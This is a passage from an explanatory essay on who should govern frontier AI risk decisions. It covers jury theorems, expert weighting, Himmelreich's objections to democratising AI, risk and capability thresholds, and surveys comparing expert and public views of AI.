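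Suppose that a popular misconception leaves each voter with only a 35% chance of being right on one question in five, and that each voter has a 60% chance on the others. The average is still 55% (0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 60%), but 101 voters now reach a correct majority about 78% of the time, rather than the 84% they would reach with a 55% chance on every question. With 1,001 voters the figure is 80%, and it won't rise further however many people vote, because adding voters brings the chance of a wrong majority closer to 100% on the questions where the misconception applies.

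Tests of AI models can easily lead many people into the same error. People who read about Claude Mythos Preview's success against Firefox might all conclude that it could do the same to a browser with its full defences, which the test did not show. Chatbots are another shared source of error. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the answers of 25 leading models covered a narrower range of moral views than exists among the world's people, and often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. If a million voters consult the same few models before voting, they may contribute far fewer than a million independent judgements.

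Experts can share errors too. If three experts all rely on the same test, and the test is wrong 10% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time, rather than the 97% expected if their errors were independent. This matters a lot for AI because many specialists trained in similar places and use the same benchmarks.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem that allows for shared sources of error. Under its assumptions, large groups do better than small ones, but they can still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a very large group can be only as good as the evidence its members share. The theorem also assumes that all members are equally competent, so it can't show that a large lay group would do better than a small group of experts.

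Discussion can move these numbers in either direction. It gives people common evidence, which makes their errors more alike, but it also lets them correct one another. According to the encyclopedia, discussion usually improves judgement, though a confident and mistaken speaker can mislead a whole group. Designers of a public body should therefore worry more about the quality of the evidence than about keeping the members apart.

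### How much should an expert's vote count?

When voters differ in ability, the most accurate way to combine their votes is to give more weight to the more able. If voters are independent, the organisers know each one's chance p of being right, and the two possible answers are equally likely at the outset, the best weight for each vote is log(p/(1−p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log(9), or about 2.20, and a lay voter who is right 55% of the time gets log(1.22), or about 0.20, so one expert counts for about eleven lay voters.

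The same formula gives no weight to the vote of someone who is right half the time. It gives negative weight to the vote of someone who is right 45% of the time, so that vote counts as evidence for the other answer. This may be statistically sound, but no one would accept it in an election.

Lay votes can make a group's decisions more accurate even when experts are right more often. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman consider a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the two strongest members decide alone. With the best weights, the group is right about 92.7% of the time. Under that rule, the two strongest members decide whenever they agree, and the other three decide by majority when they don't.

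That role for lay people is attractive, but it assumes that somebody knows who is right 90% of the time. Where nobody can check this, as with forecasts of an AI disaster, whoever assigns the weights could favour people who agree with them. Equal votes avoid Estlund's problem of agreeing on who is wise enough, but they make decisions on technical questions somewhat less accurate.

### Does diversity beat ability?

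Landemore also draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they simulated solvers searching for the highest score on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random score. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved to one if its score was higher, and stopped when none of the three steps led to a higher score. In a team, the next solver then continued from that point.

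Teams of ten random solvers did slightly better on average than teams of the ten best. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. A random team was more likely to include a solver that could make further progress.

Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random team will beat an equally large team of the best individuals chosen from a much bigger pool. Their theorem assumes that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that for every answer short of the best, some solver can improve it, and that one kind of solver is better than all the others.

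The proof depends on how the two teams are made up. The pool contains many copies of each kind of solver, so the team of the best solvers can consist entirely of copies of a single one, and 50 copies get stuck at the same answer as one. A random team that is large enough will contain every kind of solver. By assumption, at least one of them can improve any answer that isn't already the best, so the team eventually reaches the best answer.

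In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as originally stated. She argued that the repaired version was trivial because its assumptions almost contain its conclusion. She also argued that the simulation showed the well-known usefulness of randomness in searching, and that neither result supported claims about groups of people.

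Thompson is right that the theorem doesn't show that a varied group of citizens will outperform a group of engineers, because engineers are not copies of one another. Citizens may also fail to meet the first assumption, since someone who doesn't understand a computer network can mistake a harmful change for an improvement. The simulation is more useful, but its result depends on the problem. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) varied how random the scores were, and found that teams of the best solvers could beat varied teams when neighbouring points had similar scores. In such problems, skill in one part carries over to another, as it does in much of engineering.

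Ten security researchers with the same training may all try the same attacks on a model. Replacing two of them with a nurse and a fraud investigator could reveal failures that the others would not have looked for. This is a good reason to recruit varied testers, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether to release the model.

### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks that the demand for wider participation has weak foundations, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions, use so many resources that it creates injustice, produce moral oversights of its own, and be the wrong answer to the injustices that prompted the demand.

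On the objection about foundations, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI* that Himmelreich accepts the drawbacks of participation where there is coercion, a pervasive effect on people's lives, or a system of cooperation that binds people together. He argues that AI adds none of these. For example, a court that uses an algorithm was already coercive, and the powerful effects come from the court rather than the algorithm.

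Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it, and that this is a kind of coercion. That stretches the word quite far, since by the same reasoning electricity coerces people. They are more persuasive when they argue that nobody can neatly separate a technology's effects from those of the society around it. Wielinga and Buijsman give the examples of search engines and social networks, which shape millions of lives and could not exist without their algorithms. A model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview is an even clearer case, because it creates a danger that no court or agency created before it.

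Himmelreich's claim that participation duplicates existing institutions has some support from people who favour participation. *Power to the People?* (2022) concedes that legislatures and laws are better suited to settling some values, especially where the state uses force. If voters have already elected a parliament that regulates AI, they may not need another forum.

Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave too much open. A law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark, for example, would not show that the public had agreed to replace human translators with machines. They also point to Dutch municipalities, where civil servants introduced algorithms without a decision by elected politicians. A defender of Himmelreich could reply that the remedy is better law and closer supervision of civil servants. But this reply assumes that public institutions make the decisions, and companies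 still make most of the decisions about the most advanced models.

Participation is expensive. The people a system harms most may have the least time and money to attend meetings, so an open process can favour those who are already comfortable. Paying participants helps, and Wielinga and Buijsman would focus participation on decisions about whether and how to use a system, which take less unpaid work than helping to design it. They admit that some people, including many who are too ill to work, could not take part even if paid. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should weigh the expense of participation against the damage from a harmful system, including later repairs and lost trust. This comparison may favour participation for a high-risk model, but it does not justify a public inquiry into every minor update.

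The worry about moral oversights is harder to dismiss. Public attention goes to vivid problems, so a forum on AI might spend far more time on chatbot romance than on biological weapons. *The urban right to AI* also acknowledges that organised interests can capture a public body and that local discussions can repeat existing patterns of exclusion. Experts have blind spots and financial ties too, so this objection alone is not a reason to prefer them. Still, someone has to put neglected dangers on the agenda, because the public may not do so unprompted.

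Himmelreich's last objection is that more participation may not help when, for example, a hiring system discriminates against a minority and the majority is content with it. Wielinga and Buijsman partly agree, since they do not think simple majority voting is enough to fix the problem. They think a process that represents the affected groups and gives their views real weight would probably help, although they accept that other remedies might work better.

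The two sides are closer than the title of Himmelreich's paper implies. He wants to make the agencies and executives that already govern AI more democratic, which could still leave the public with final control. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that several common objections to democratising AI rest on misconceptions, though they accept that it may have drawbacks. A voter who can dismiss a government for running a bad safety agency has power over AI without attending a workshop. How much power depends on whether the agency can overrule companies and whether voters can find out what it did.

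### When there may be no right answer

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer before the vote. Whether a model can complete a simulated attack is such a question. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to whether a company should tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand people. If there isn't, no voter can be right 55% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply.

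Some philosophers believe that moral questions do have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a society's existing shared values could supply a standard, provided that they don't depend on the vote itself. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that the legitimacy argument begins with doubt about whether correct moral answers exist, while the argument from numbers assumes that they do. Supporters of democracy who rely on both arguments have to explain how they are compatible.

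A vote can also measure which option serves most people's interests. The encyclopedia describes theorems in which each person judges only what serves their own interests. Suppose that releasing a model would be bad for 60% of people and good for 40%, and that each person has a 70% chance of judging their own case correctly. The expected vote against release is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. With 1,001 independent voters in these proportions, the majority will oppose release more than 99% of the time, even if no voter knows what is good for everyone.

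This suits questions about acceptable risk better than the original theorem does, because people have some authority about their own lives. But it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If the release would save 60% of people a few minutes a day and expose the other 40% to a serious risk of ruin, a majority voting correctly for its own interests would still approve it.

With more than two options, there may not even be a stable majority. Condorcet discovered this problem as well. Imagine three equal groups deciding what to do with a model that is good at hacking:

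| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders who want a head start | Restrict it to partners | Release it | Withhold it |
| Critics of concentrated power | Release it | Withhold it | Restrict it to partners |
| Cautious voters | Withhold it | Restrict it to partners | Release it |

Two-thirds of people prefer restricting the model over releasing it, two-thirds prefer releasing it over withholding it, and two-thirds prefer withholding it over restricting it. Whichever option wins, most people would rather have another one. If the organisers hold two votes in succession, they can produce any result by choosing which pair goes first.

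Experts with these preferences would face the same problem, so it is not a reason to give them the decision. But the problem means that a vote on values can be fair without revealing what the public "really" wants, and that control over the agenda is a large part of public control. For example, a company that asks people to choose between release and restriction has already ruled out withholding the model.

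The legitimacy argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the public finding a correct answer. People who must live with a risk can have a claim to equal influence over it even when no choice is demonstrably best. But the 40% in the earlier example have the same claim, and a majority vote alone doesn't honour it. A limit on the risk that any release may impose on any one person would protect them, and voters are more likely to accept such a limit before they know which group they will be in.

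## The case for dividing the work between public and experts

Supporters of a division of labour think the public should choose the aims and the acceptable level of risk, while experts work out how to achieve the aims and check whether a given system is within the limit. For example, voters could agree on the largest risk that releasing a model may impose on any one person, even though few of them could tell whether a particular model stays within it. Similarly, a taxi passenger can be in control without knowing the way, as long as she chooses the destination and would notice if the driver took her somewhere else.

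Dividing the work works only if experts stick to the aims the public chose and can answer the technical questions without making important value judgements of their own.

### From Habermas to betting markets

*Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) summarises three ways science and politics can work together, which the German sociologist Jürgen Habermas described in 1963. Under decisionism, politicians who know little science dominate a professional administration. Under technocracy, a specialised, scientifically well-informed administration dominates the politicians. Under pragmatism, the two work together and neither is in charge.

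A strict division of labour is closest to decisionism, in which politicians set aims and specialists carry them out. Pragmatism leaves more room for each side to change the other's mind. This is useful for AI because people often can't say what they want until they know what they would have to give up to get it. A public that asks for "no models that can hack" might reconsider after learning that defenders use the same ability to find and fix flaws.

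Sager surveyed the Swiss cantons about their alcohol prevention policies to see how such arrangements perform. Overall, cantons did best when administrators dominated but had close ties to scientists, which is not quite an equal partnership. However, Sager judged the cantons on policy design and the services they delivered, and these measures don't show whether the cantons pursued the aims their citizens would have chosen.

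In a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012) thinks citizens can stay in control, or "in the driver's seat", if they choose society's basic aims, including the trade-offs between its values and the limits on what the state may do. In his account, parties put together packages of aims, voters choose between them, and legislators bargain over the result. Officials and scientists then work out how to achieve the aims.

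Christiano divides the work this way because people learn about values and their own interests in everyday life, while understanding policy takes full-time work. Most voters already have other jobs, and one vote has so little effect that they gain little by studying policy. He thinks the choice of aims favours some groups over others much more often than scientific theories do, so people have more reason to insist on an equal say in it.

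He warns that officials may not pursue the chosen aims faithfully, and that decision-makers who aren't scientists may ignore the best available knowledge. He relies on several mechanisms to prevent both, including solidarity (experts who share a group's aims have a reason to serve them), competition and sanctions. These mechanisms can filter out theories that hardly any experts support, but they can't show a voter which of two respectable theories is true.

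Christiano originally thought a society was democratic as long as experts pursued the citizens' aims, even if the citizens didn't know whether this was happening. But in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he accepts that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence, and a way to respond when they lose it. They don't need to study the science themselves if rival experts will raise the alarm when something is badly wrong. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because outside experts can't raise the alarm about safety tests that a government keeps secret.

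In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson wants to separate values from facts without relying on official experts. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law whenever the betting clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare. Hanson would not simply put experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who know most.

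Suppose the proposal is to allow the release of a powerful model. One market estimates national welfare in five years if the model is released, and a second market estimates it if the model is not released. If the price is 102 in the first market and 101 in the second, the government allows the release, and everyone who bet in the second market gets their money back.

Hanson notes that betting markets have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. But people could check those predictions quickly and repeatedly. Traders have much less to learn from when they bet on whether a model will cause a disaster that has never happened. Someone who correctly bets on the worst disasters may also never collect the winnings, so market prices would tend to understate those risks.

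Hanson called futarchy untried, and *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) considers 33 issues in its design. Even if the markets worked perfectly, whoever wrote the welfare measure would still have to settle the hardest question about values, which is how many small benefits justify a slight chance of catastrophe.

### Current versions for AI

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public define the values and priorities for AI and that experts handle the technical implementation. Rose, who worked on public engagement at Meta, thinks this would free experts from constant political fights. He would also have experts decide matters the public cannot see, such as national security. This is a large exception, since the American government withheld its testing framework on national security grounds.

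Rose's evidence includes Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as officials introduced new digital tools and changed how they communicated. But trust can grow without decisions getting better, and other events in Taiwan during those six years may also have contributed to the rise.

*The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis by Rashid Mushkani, applies a similar idea to cities. A city would ask different groups what they value and record their disagreements instead of averaging their answers into a single score. The groups would then negotiate standards for engineers to build into the city's AI systems.

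In Montréal, 30 community organisations spent two years helping create a dataset for judging images of public spaces. They produced 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria. The researchers then used people's choices between pairs of images to retrain an image generator. Residents preferred the retrained version in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, but were neutral in 1,100. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a reason for more public discussion and warns against forcing them into a preference that engineers can optimise.

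The Montréal project also shows how technical work can involve value judgments. Reducing 634 concepts to six criteria is a normal step in building a dataset, but someone has to decide which differences between people's concerns matter enough to keep.

The division can also be applied to a citizens' assembly, which could in principle take on four tasks:

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Why |
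|---|---|---|
| State values and acceptable risk | The assembly | It calls for judgement about shared aims, and there is time to deliberate |
| Diagnose a technical incident | Specialists | It calls for speed and expertise, and the details may help attackers |
| Choose an emergency response | Officials, within limits the assembly helped to set | There is no time to deliberate during the emergency |
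| Review what institutions did | The assembly | It calls for a judgement about whether they kept to accepted rules |

Dividing the work this way is a sensible starting point, although the tasks overlap. Suppose hackers use a model to shut down several hospitals, and officials respond by cutting off all of the model's users for three days. To judge whether three days was too long, an assembly has to know what the officials knew on the first morning. The officials under review may be the people best able to explain this, so the assembly would need the original records and help from experts who took no part in the decision.

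### How likely must danger be before a developer withholds a model?

A simple calculation shows where the public's judgement and the experts' estimate would each fit. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If the developer withholds a harmless model, people lose its benefits, a loss of C. If the developer releases a dangerous one, the loss is L. Both losses are measured relative to the outcome of the right decision, so a right decision has a loss of zero.

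| Decision | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | C |
| Release | L | 0 |

The expected cost of releasing the model is p × L, and the expected cost of withholding it is (1 − p) × C. Withholding is therefore better when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C. Dividing by C + L gives the rule:

**Withhold the model if p > C/(C + L).**

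The cut-off depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other.

| Loss from wrongly releasing, compared with wrongly withholding | Cut-off | Decision if the probability of danger is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as bad | 10% | Release |
| 19 times as bad | 5% | Either |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | Withhold |

Two people can agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether to release it, without either making a mistake, because they can weigh the harms of a wrong decision differently. An expert who believes the chance is 5% and tells the public only that the model is "safe" to release has already decided that releasing a dangerous model is less than 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one. The public may not realise that anyone made this choice.

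The ratio also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a wrongful release would do 99 units of damage, 9 of them to the developer, and the developer would lose 1 unit by wrongly withholding the model. A developer that counts only its own losses has a cut-off of 10%, so it releases the model at a probability of 5%. If everyone's losses count, and the total loss from withholding is still 1, the cut-off is 1% and the model is withheld. A developer can therefore be honest about the probability and still make the wrong decision for society.

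Real decisions often involve more than two options. A developer can run more tests or, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, give a model only to selected partners. Each option needs its own row in the table, with its own losses. The rule also compares options by their average loss, which some people will think gives too little weight to catastrophes. They can correct for this by making L larger, but that is another value judgement.

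### Can experts leave the value judgements to others?

The work would divide cleanly if the public chose the ratio and experts supplied only the probability. The philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that scientists cannot limit themselves to supplying probabilities. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

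People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked the question in that form.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If a scientist declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable, the verdict will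 be wrong for one of them, but both can use the probability.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that this was a serious difficulty for his view, which needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable.

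In practice, Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still a big improvement. Reporting 5% rather than 6% may involve a value judgement, but a much smaller one than saying "safe", because people with very different priorities can still use the number. The difference between 5% and 6% matters only when the cut-off is close to both.

The doctor and the vet can make different decisions about using a vaccine, but nobody can opt out of the danger from a released model. Society therefore needs a single cut-off, which is a good reason to choose it publicly.

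In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the format in which they must report results. If an agency asks for a rating of low, medium or high risk, an evaluator whose estimate lies on the border between low and medium has to choose one, and the better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A finer scale would reduce this problem, but the evaluator may not control the format.

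The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that estimating risk is not value-free, a problem that better reporting can't remove. People traditionally thought of risk regulation as two steps, in which experts estimated the risk and others then negotiated about what to do. Only the second step was supposed to involve contentious values. In her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), Douglas looked at research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and found problems of interpretation in studies of human populations, laboratory animals and biochemistry.

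Douglas argues that values enter when scientists choose their methods and classify their data, before they calculate any probability. Suppose a pathologist testing a chemical finds a growth in a rat's liver that might be a tumour. Counting it as one raises the estimated danger of the chemical. If the slide is ambiguous, the pathologist has to consider whether overestimating the danger would be worse than underestimating it.

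AI evaluators face similar choices. Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30% and the attempts were independent, a test with one attempt would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability. With five attempts, the chance falls to about 17% (0.7⁵), and with ten it falls to about 3%. Extra attempts take time and money, so whoever designs the test has to decide how great a chance of missing a danger is acceptable.

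Someone who wants to keep values out of risk assessment could rightly answer that evaluators should still aim for accuracy with whatever method they choose. Nothing in Douglas's argument allows evaluators to adjust the results to get the decision they prefer. Evaluators can also return some of the choices to the public. For example, the public could decide to accept at most a 5% chance of missing an ability that appears in three attempts out of ten. Eight attempts leave a 5.8% chance of missing it and nine leave 4%, so the evaluators would need nine.

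Most choices are harder to express as a number. Evaluators decide which dangers to look for, what tools to give the model and how skilled an attacker to imagine using it. No assembly could vote on all of these. At best, it could require evaluators to disclose any choice that might change the decision, and have independent specialists look for any they left out.

### Turning an acceptable risk into a limit on ability

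Safety policies for AI usually limit what a model can do, although people ultimately care about harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explained in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* how limits on capability and limits on risk could work together. A risk threshold might be the maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime. A capability threshold might be a hacking task that a model must not be able to do without further safeguards.

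Safety decisions should depend on risk, but a model's abilities are much easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies first define an acceptable level of risk, then trace the ways an ability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high. The amount of computing power used in training is even easier to measure, but it is such a poor indicator of risk that it should only determine which models need a closer look.

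This procedure fits the division of labour well, because the public could choose the acceptable risk and experts could work out the rest. Suppose the public accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model will help someone carry out an attack that kills a thousand people. Experts estimate that ten groups would attempt this each year, and that a model with a certain level of biological knowledge would give each group a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The total risk is about 1 in 200, five times the limit. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten attempts, the risk would fall to about 1 in 2,000 and the developer could release the model.

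Now suppose there are fifty such groups instead of ten. With the same model and safeguards, the risk is about 1 in 400, which is above the limit. A capability threshold would not detect this change, because the model has not changed. Someone has to keep checking that the threshold still matches the risk the public agreed to.

The arguments of Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas apply to this procedure. Declaring that a model is below a capability threshold means accepting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence, as Rudner described. Evaluators could instead follow Jeffrey and report, say, a 15% chance that the model has passed the threshold, leaving others to decide whether that is too high. But as Douglas's argument implies, the 15% would still depend on the evaluators' choices of tasks and of how many attempts to give the model.

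Even a precise public limit can leave experts with large value judgements. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this and require operators to keep any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable". This typically means reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Deciding what counts as "grossly more" is partly a value judgement, and somebody has to make it across a hundredfold range of risk.

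The public's limit might also have less influence in practice than it appears to. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine decisions. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and treat the risk threshold as one consideration among several. This is reasonable when the estimates are poor, but it gives considerable power back to whoever weighs the considerations.

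Two years later, capability thresholds were still usually used as a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that these thresholds mostly reflect whether a harm is possible, and often leave out how likely it is and what is happening outside the model. This makes safeguards harder to justify, because they aren't tied to a specific way people could get hurt. The paper lists the lack of a meaningful link between acceptance criteria and harm as an unsolved problem, and includes affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

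They also describe a newer practice that could defeat a public limit altogether. Many developers now measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Depending on the company, the baseline may be its own previous model, a competitor's model or an earlier state of the world. Suppose the public allows each release to raise the existing risk by no more than 10%. Eight releases could each obey the rule and together more than double the risk, since 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14.

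The choice of baseline determines how much danger people live with, even though it looks technical. To control the total risk, the public has to set a fixed limit on it. Someone then has to add up the risk from every company's models, which no developer can do by testing only its own.

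## Whether AI experts agree and are independent

Leaving technical questions to experts works best if the experts broadly agree. If they don't, someone has to choose which to believe. Experts also need to be free to report what they find, even when it would cost a developer money.

### Who experts think should set the limits

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how to set limits for AI. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, most of them from a network that advises the OECD on AI policy, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

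| Question | Answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| | AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| | Panels of companies, governments, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Who should give input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
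| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | The people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |

The experts clearly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone, as the companies largely do now. The public's input got the lowest score of the six groups, though still a positive one. Some participants warned that lay people, including those most at risk, often know too little about the technology to contribute much.

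Experts have no special authority on who has the right to decide, for the reasons Dahl gave. So a company that sets its own limits can't defend doing so by saying that experts recommend it.

The participants only mildly favoured basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), borrowing limits from other industries (0.61) and comparing costs and benefits (0.59). They were neutral about inferring an acceptable risk from what people already tolerate in activities such as driving (−0.02). The questionnaire had no option for asking the public how much risk it would accept.

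Schuett and colleagues also ran an online consultation open to anyone, but only 45 people took part. They included well-known AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker, and at least three people who had answered the expert survey. The consultation is therefore very weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

### Where the experts split

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to check whether a system has passed a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence the choice of thresholds (1.54). They also thought companies might downplay risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit (1.44).

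Participants agreed less about how thresholds should work. They were most divided over whether some thresholds should depend on the computing power used to train a model. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the average, was 0.97. It would be 1 if half somewhat agreed and half somewhat disagreed. They were almost as divided over whether capability thresholds should determine when a developer pauses its work.

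On average, participants were neutral (0.00) on whether risk estimates are too unreliable to support a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any system above a risk threshold. Without such a rule, a limit chosen by the public would have much less force.

Participants from the private sector also answered some questions differently from everyone else:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
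| Regulators or companies should use training compute to identify systems that need closer scrutiny | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Models that anyone can download should have separate thresholds | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| A company should tell an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| The weaknesses of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 0.7 | 1.5 |
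| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Self-interest could explain some of these differences, since the first three measures would subject companies to more scrutiny or rules. Private-sector participants may also have more expertise on matters such as how poorly computing power predicts risk. Expertise is a less convincing explanation for the difference on notifying a public body, which is mostly a question about accountability.

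However, only about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector, and the named participants came from firms such as PwC and IBM as well as Google and Microsoft. Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative".

Experts differ far more about extreme risks. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an older study, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all specialists in relevant fields, saw a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. This selection probably makes the gap wider than it is among experts generally.

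The institute later set up a larger panel to make forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported wide disagreement among the panel's experts, but no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Working in industry may therefore affect people's views on regulation more than their forecasts. However, the leaders of the top AI companies expected considerably faster progress than the median expert.

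All such surveys have weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that optimists may be more likely to work in the field and answer surveys about it, and that rewording a question can change the answers substantially. No one has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

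### Do experts and the public disagree about facts or values?

In 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found the experts through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups' answers. The public sample represents the US adult population, but the expert results represent only the experts who replied.

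| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Today's AI would do better than people at driving passengers around | 51% | 19% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
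| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The questions about jobs and driving are factual, and experts and the public answered them very differently. Experts were not always more optimistic, since they were almost twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers. Whether AI's effect will be "positive" is partly a question of fact and partly one of values.

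The groups were much closer on control. More than half of each worried that government regulation would not go far enough, and far fewer worried that it would go too far. Public opinion has remained negative since then. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) cites a recent Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

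Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) separated facts from values more carefully in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academics, most of them also in Germany, to rate short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs". Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky and useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

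Academics and the public broadly agreed about which scenarios were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73, although the public gave higher ratings to the destruction of humanity and to a loss of human control. Perceived benefits influenced the academics' overall ratings 3.19 times as much as perceived risks did, compared with 1.95 times for the public's ratings.

It would be natural to conclude that the groups disagree about AI because experts care less about risk, but the study's own numbers point elsewhere. On a scale from −100 to 100, the academics' average overall rating was −4 and the public's was −20. The public's average ratings were 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit. Putting these into the formula that best fits the academics' answers gives:

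−10.1 − (0.195 × 34.7) + (0.623 × −5.2) ≈ −20

This is the same overall rating the public gave. The academics gave less weight to risk, but their formula starts from a lower baseline (−10.1), and these differences roughly cancel out. Almost all of the gap in average ratings therefore comes from how risky and useful each group thinks AI will be.

Better evidence might narrow that gap but not close it, because what people find useful depends partly on what they want. The expert sample was also weak. Brauner and colleagues recruited it largely through their own contacts and publicly listed email addresses, and more than half of its members described their knowledge as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert.

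### Who employs the experts, and what outsiders can see

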